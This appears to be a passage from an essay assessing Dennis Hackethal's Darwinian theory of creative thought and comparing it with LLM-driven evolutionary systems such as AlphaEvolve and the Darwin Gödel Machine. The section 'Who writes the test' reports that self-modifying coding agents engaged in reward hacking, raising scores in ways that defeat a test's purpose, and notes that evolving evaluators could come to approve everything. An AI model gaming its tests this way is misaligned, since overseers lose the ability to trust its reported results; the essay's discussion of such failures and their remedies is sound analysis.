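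Hoeppner accepts that criticism might evolve among ideas, as eyes did among animals, but sees no selection pressure for it. Eyes evolved because animals that saw better left more offspring, so an idea that detects contradictions would need some similar advantage. It might gain one by erasing the ideas it contradicts and copying itself into the space, but an idea that erased all its neighbours would gain even more space, so selection would favour that one. Selection would favour erasing only contradictory ideas if ideas needed one another in order to copy themselves, as the genes in one body do, but not otherwise. Hackethal's theory would then have to explain what makes ideas depend on one another.

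Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, shows that Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has the same form as selection among replicators without variation. In one step, B's share of the copies rises from 10/110 to 13/123. The probability of a hypothesis would rise by the same amount if the evidence were 1.3/1.1 times as likely under it as under its rival. The evidence determines how fast a hypothesis gains probability, but Hackethal's theory has nothing that plays this part for ideas. Iacovacci notes, however, that the likeness no longer holds once there is mutation.

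Hackethal does not seem to have published a reply to the 2021 critique. Hoeppner hasn't refuted the theory, because criticism might still emerge from competing replicators in a way nobody has thought of. But until someone works out how, a programmer who follows the theory can write only the part that produces guesses, without the part that criticizes them.

### Is creative thought Darwinian at all?

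Psychologists were arguing about Darwinian theories of creativity long before Hackethal proposed his. Dean Keith Simonton, who took up Campbell's approach, studied the sketches Picasso made for *Guernica* and concluded that their progress toward the finished painting was uneven, as one would expect if Picasso worked by trial and error. Gabora (2007), in *Why the Creative Process is Not Darwinian*, doubts the measurement. Her students needed well over an hour to order the 79 sketches, and she suspects that tired judges may account for some of the unevenness. She also argues that uneven progress, even if real, would not make the process Darwinian.

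Darwin had to explain how species change even though animals don't pass on the traits they acquire during their lives. Gabora sees no such puzzle about ideas, which keep the changes people make to them. For example, after someone first put a handle on a cup, people kept making cups with handles. She adds that thoughts come one after another and that each changes the standard for judging the next, so no two are ever judged by the same standard.

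A changing standard does not refute Hackethal's theory, because organisms also change the conditions under which their rivals compete. Nor does the fact that conscious thoughts come one after another, since in his theory the rival ideas exist together below awareness. The inheritance of changes is harder for him to answer. If people deliberately improve an idea and the improved version gets copied, most progress may come from the improving. Gabora and Kauffman argue that change of this kind accumulates so quickly that it would outweigh the effect of selection. Hackethal would have to show that deliberate improvement is itself a product of the unconscious competition between ideas.

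Gabora and Kauffman also question whether the number of versions of an idea matters. They imagine someone with 30 candidate ideas, ten each of types A, B and C. Under Darwinian selection, the next generation might contain 15, 5 and 10, and eventually every candidate would be a version of A. They know of no evidence that creative thought works like this. A person leans toward whichever idea seems best, not toward A because 60% of the candidates are versions of it. This contradicts Calvin's view that the larger choir wins, and it is an equally strong objection to Hoeppner's variant, in which a weight of 60 would beat a weight of 40.

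In *Darwinism, Memes, and Creativity*, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2005) asks more generally whether Darwinian accounts of creativity and culture describe the facts correctly, whether they explain anything, and whether what they explain is new. She concludes that they are either wrong or unjustified, or else restate what everyone already knew. She also distinguishes several meanings of "blind" variation, including that nobody has justified a new idea in advance and that nothing directs it toward a solution. Popper's theory of knowledge requires only that new ideas lack this justification, whereas Hackethal's copying errors are also undirected, which is a much stronger claim about how people think.

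Hackethal adds to Popper's view that people make guesses and drop the bad ones the claim that a mind contains populations of ideas that copy themselves. Nobody has yet observed such a population, but without this claim Kronfeldner could fairly call the theory a restatement of Popper. Hoeppner would replace each population with a number to save memory, which Hackethal cannot accept without giving up much of what makes the theory his own.

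## After 2020: what was built, and how the program compares with AI in 2026

Hoeppner's objection about criticism would be much weaker if someone wrote software in which competing ideas began to criticize one another. A brief search in December 2026 found no code, demonstration or test of the theory by Hackethal. The search did not cover his blog, the most likely place for such work, so some may exist.

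Hackethal released 23 episodes of "Artificial Creativity", the last on 19 November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In *Theories of AGI*, the July 2020 episode with Hoeppner, Hackethal noticed that he had changed his mind about how urgently people should pursue whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its mind. An emulation could give researchers a working mind without the explanation Hackethal wants, though they could at least pause and inspect it.

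The topics of a later interview, "How Ideas Evolve", include ideas as software functions, selective pressure in the mind and a "meta-algorithm". Hackethal also started *Liberty Through Reason*, a blog about rationality, freedom and education. The new subjects don't show that he gave up on AGI, and in 2025 he was still defending the book against a critic he accused of misquoting it.

### Sentience and the ability to criticize

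In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hackethal says sentience comes entirely from a critical ability, which he thinks no animal has. Like Deutsch, he considers the ability all-or-nothing. He says a stag has no more of it than a stag beetle and doubts that either has any, though he thinks the right programming could make both sentient. In his view, animals resemble people only when people are acting automatically, as sleepwalkers do.

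He also defended this view in a debate with the philosopher Walter Veit, who thinks animals are sentient. In *Sentience, with Walter Veit, Dennis Hackethal, and Matt Guttman*, Lövgren lists a third position, Guttman's, that the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with experience at all really is hard. If Guttman is right, even a complete account of criticism might leave sentience unexplained.

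Hackethal doesn't have a complete account of criticism yet. In the 2020 theory, people differ from animals because their ideas copy themselves, while in the forum comments they differ because they can criticize. Both can be true if copying gives rise to criticism, but Hoeppner found that step missing. The comments don't describe how criticism works, so Hackethal now needs the missing step to explain sentience as well as knowledge.

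What counts as criticism also matters. Hoeppner's example program detects that "my cat is calico" conflicts with "my cat is male". If this is criticism, then a few lines of code are sentient, which hardly anyone would accept. If it isn't, Hackethal has to specify what the program lacks.

The sleepwalkers raise a similar difficulty because they have the critical ability but aren't using it. If having the ability is enough for sentience, then animals' resemblance to sleepwalkers is no evidence that animals feel nothing. If sentience requires using it, then someone in too much pain to think would not feel the pain.

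Hackethal says no experiment on animals would change his mind, because he considers the question philosophical. But by Deutsch's maxim, anyone who understood the critical ability could program it, so working software would be better evidence for Hackethal's view than any observation of animals.

### Evolution with a language model

Evolutionary algorithms, meanwhile, improved a great deal because programmers found a better source of variation. In Koza's genetic programming, mutations are random. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) traces a line of work since 2022 in which a large language model makes the changes. Such a model is trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and it can write code.

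The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a fitness function written as code. The system picks programs from its database and uses language models to modify them. It runs and scores the new versions, and adds only the best correct ones to the database.

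AlphaEvolve also has to keep one successful program and its near-copies from taking over. It can divide the population into islands that evolve separately, or balance a program's score against features such as its length, so that different kinds of program survive. The earlier example of a mind in two halves was a small island model, in which the slower idea A kept its half because B couldn't spread there. A mind that works as Hackethal proposes might need something similar, since it could later need an idea that is now being outcompeted.

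AlphaEvolve is well suited to mathematics. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that Georgiev and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in analysis, geometry and combinatorics. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source imitation on a problem that is easy to state. The simplest version is to fill a grid with zeros and as many ones as possible, so that no two rows have ones in the same two columns. In a three-by-three grid, the rows 110, 101 and 011 contain six ones and obey the rule, but adding a seventh anywhere would break it. Changing the first row to 111, for example, makes it share its first and third columns with the second row. For many larger grids, nobody knows the maximum number of ones.

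The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, evolves a coding agent rather than solutions to a given problem. It is named after the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. The Darwinian version changes its code without such a proof and tests the result on programming tasks, which is close to Popper's replacement of proof with testing.

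The system evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code that lets it edit files and run programs. The agents rewrite that code. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system keeps an archive of the agents it produces so it can explore several lines of descent at once. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, reported that the agents' score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, rose from 20% to 50%.

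Several successors changed what evolves or how the system selects. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes all of an agent's descendants into account, since a mediocre agent may have excellent ones. In Hyperagents, the procedure that makes modifications can itself be modified. Hyra, a relative of AlphaEvolve, lets the evaluator evolve.

| System | What varies | Where variants come from | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|
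| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve a given problem | A language model | An evaluator, usually from the user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a coding agent | The agent itself | Scores on programming tasks |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for changing it | The agent itself | Scores on tasks |
| Hyra | Programs and the evaluator | Language-model agents | An evaluator that also changes |
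| Hackethal's theory | Ideas in one mind | Copying errors | Competition to be copied |

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-copying than AlphaEvolve does, because each agent writes its own altered successor. Hyperagents come closer still, because the copying itself can evolve. The same is true of organisms, whose genes build the machinery that copies genes. But in both AI systems a surrounding program decides which agents have successors, so being good at copying itself doesn't help an agent unless it also scores well.

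The bigger difference from Hackethal's theory is in how variations are produced. A language model's training steers it toward changes that a programmer might plausibly make, so its suggestions are not blind. But they are not justified in advance either, and the evaluator rejects many. In Kronfeldner's terms, they are unjustified but not undirected, which is enough to count as conjectures in Popper's sense. These systems are therefore evidence against the idea that conjectures must come from copying errors. But they don't explain how people guess, because the models learned to guess well from what people had written.

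### Who writes the test

People still do much of the work in these systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, which it calls AlphaEvolve's fitness function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Deutsch made the same complaint about walking robots, that people did much of the work.

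But the grid problem shows a limit to Deutsch's argument that judges need the ability they are testing for. A short program can judge a grid by counting the ones and checking for two rows that break the rule. The programmer needn't know the best grid or how to find it. The program also works in line with Popper's theory, since a single offending pair of rows refutes a candidate. Deutsch's point still applies to an explanation of dark matter, because nobody knows how to write a short program that would recognize one.

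Testing is harder for systems that modify themselves. *Infinity Machine* mentions that the Darwin Gödel Machine's builders documented reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the test's purpose. The Infinity Machine is an AI agent for research. Its designers accept only claims that independent software can verify, so the agent cannot write its own test. The agent can also change its own code, but its discoveries so far come from the unmodified version.

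*Organon* (2026) describes another remedy, a method called RRSI, which discourages changes that help only on a particular benchmark, produce unstable gains or use more resources without good reason. This is a sort of criticism, but people chose the criteria.

Hyra's evolving evaluator is the most interesting of these for Hackethal's purposes, because a mind has to improve its standards as well as its ideas. It also faces a version of Hoeppner's problem. Just as a mind could remove every contradiction by forgetting everything, an evaluator could evolve to approve everything. So something has to select among the evaluators, and if the programmer supplies it, the programmer is still supplying a fitness function, now for evaluators.

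### Progress toward a mind

In 2012, Deutsch judged that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. According to the description of Hackethal's podcast, building AGI requires rejecting research on narrow AI. These views had become much harder to defend by the end of 2026. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve found new constructions in mathematics. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi describe how the language model GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics.

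The model simplified a series of expressions, found a pattern and proposed a general formula. A different version of the model reached the same formula by reasoning through the problem and wrote a formal proof. Franceschelli and Musolesi consider this closer to induction than to inventing a new law. A Popperian would call the formula a conjecture, since the pattern alone did not guarantee that it was correct.

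Someone who agrees with Deutsch could reply that such mathematical work is the easiest case for a machine, since people had already posed the problems and can check a proof step by step even if they couldn't have found it. That is a fair point about how far the results generalize, but it doesn't defend the claim that an entity either creates knowledge universally or creates none. If that claim were true, the systems behind these results would either already be people or have created no knowledge. It would be strange to say that a new formula and its proof contained no new knowledge. The simplest solution is to accept, as Nielson and Elton do, that a system can create some knowledge without being a universal explainer.

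Language models still rely heavily on people to pose the problem. Franceschelli and Musolesi observe that the most creative outputs come from careful prompts, and that the results tend to be slop without a specific prompt that encourages originality. They quote Einstein and Infeld, who thought that formulating a problem often matters more than solving it.

In Hackethal's account, programming also begins with a problem, so a system that needs someone to supply one leaves out the first step. That may change, since a model's own reasoning steps might eventually serve the same purpose as a good prompt.

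Franceschelli and Musolesi also reject the all-or-nothing view of creativity. They follow the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distinguished combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style or field, and changing the field itself so that new thoughts become possible. They accept that AI agents do the first two but doubt that agents can do the third, because a language model samples from patterns in what people have already written. If an agent invented a new non-Euclidean geometry, that would be a sign that they were wrong.

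Their argument may be too broad, since people also learn from what others have written. They also exempt models that later training has pushed away from the human pattern, and developers now do a lot of such training. Their more lasting point is that creativity in the product and creativity in the process are different questions, and Hackethal asks about the process. A machine's proof of a theorem doesn't show how a person would have thought of it, so these results leave his question open even though they undermine the podcast's dismissal of narrow AI.

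### Doubts among the Popperians

Bruce Nielson, a Popperian whom Hackethal thanked in the book, has kept testing Deutsch's ideas. Deutsch's 2012 essay led him to go back to university for a master's degree in AI, and a decade later he devoted a podcast episode to how much of the essay had held up. In *The Theory of Anything*, Nielson (2024) also gave three apparent counterexamples, besides the walking robot, to Deutsch's view that only biological evolution and human minds create knowledge: the immune system, trade secrets and animal learning.

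Nielson then tried to save Deutsch's view by putting the exceptions in their own category, "simul-knowledge". He found the category easy to define, because Deutsch's published definition of knowledge already covers it unless people add unstated conditions. So the definition leaves out whatever makes human knowledge special. This affects Hackethal too, because he builds on the same definition and needs a sharp distinction between people and everything else.

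In a later episode of *The Theory of Anything*, with Dan Gish as guest, Nielson and Johansen ask whether it makes sense to deny that OpenAI and DeepMind are at least an important stepping stone toward human-level creativity. They also discuss an argument popular among Deutsch's followers, that AI is the opposite of human intelligence because it obeys and people don't.

Nielson traces part of the disagreement to Deutsch. He thinks today's critical rationalists have drifted from Popper, partly because Deutsch reinterpreted Popper while trying to solve real problems in the original theory. One difference is that Popper gave special importance to theories that observation could refute, while Deutsch extends Popper's method to criticism of any idea. By Popper's standard, a theory of the mind that no observation could refute has a serious fault, even if nobody has found a contradiction in it.

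Nielson also returned to the question of where conjectures come from. He found that Popper says little about it and looked instead to Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and describes the mind as a system of feedback loops that refer to themselves. These loops are another possible source of conjectures, and they don't require a mind to fill up with copies of ideas.
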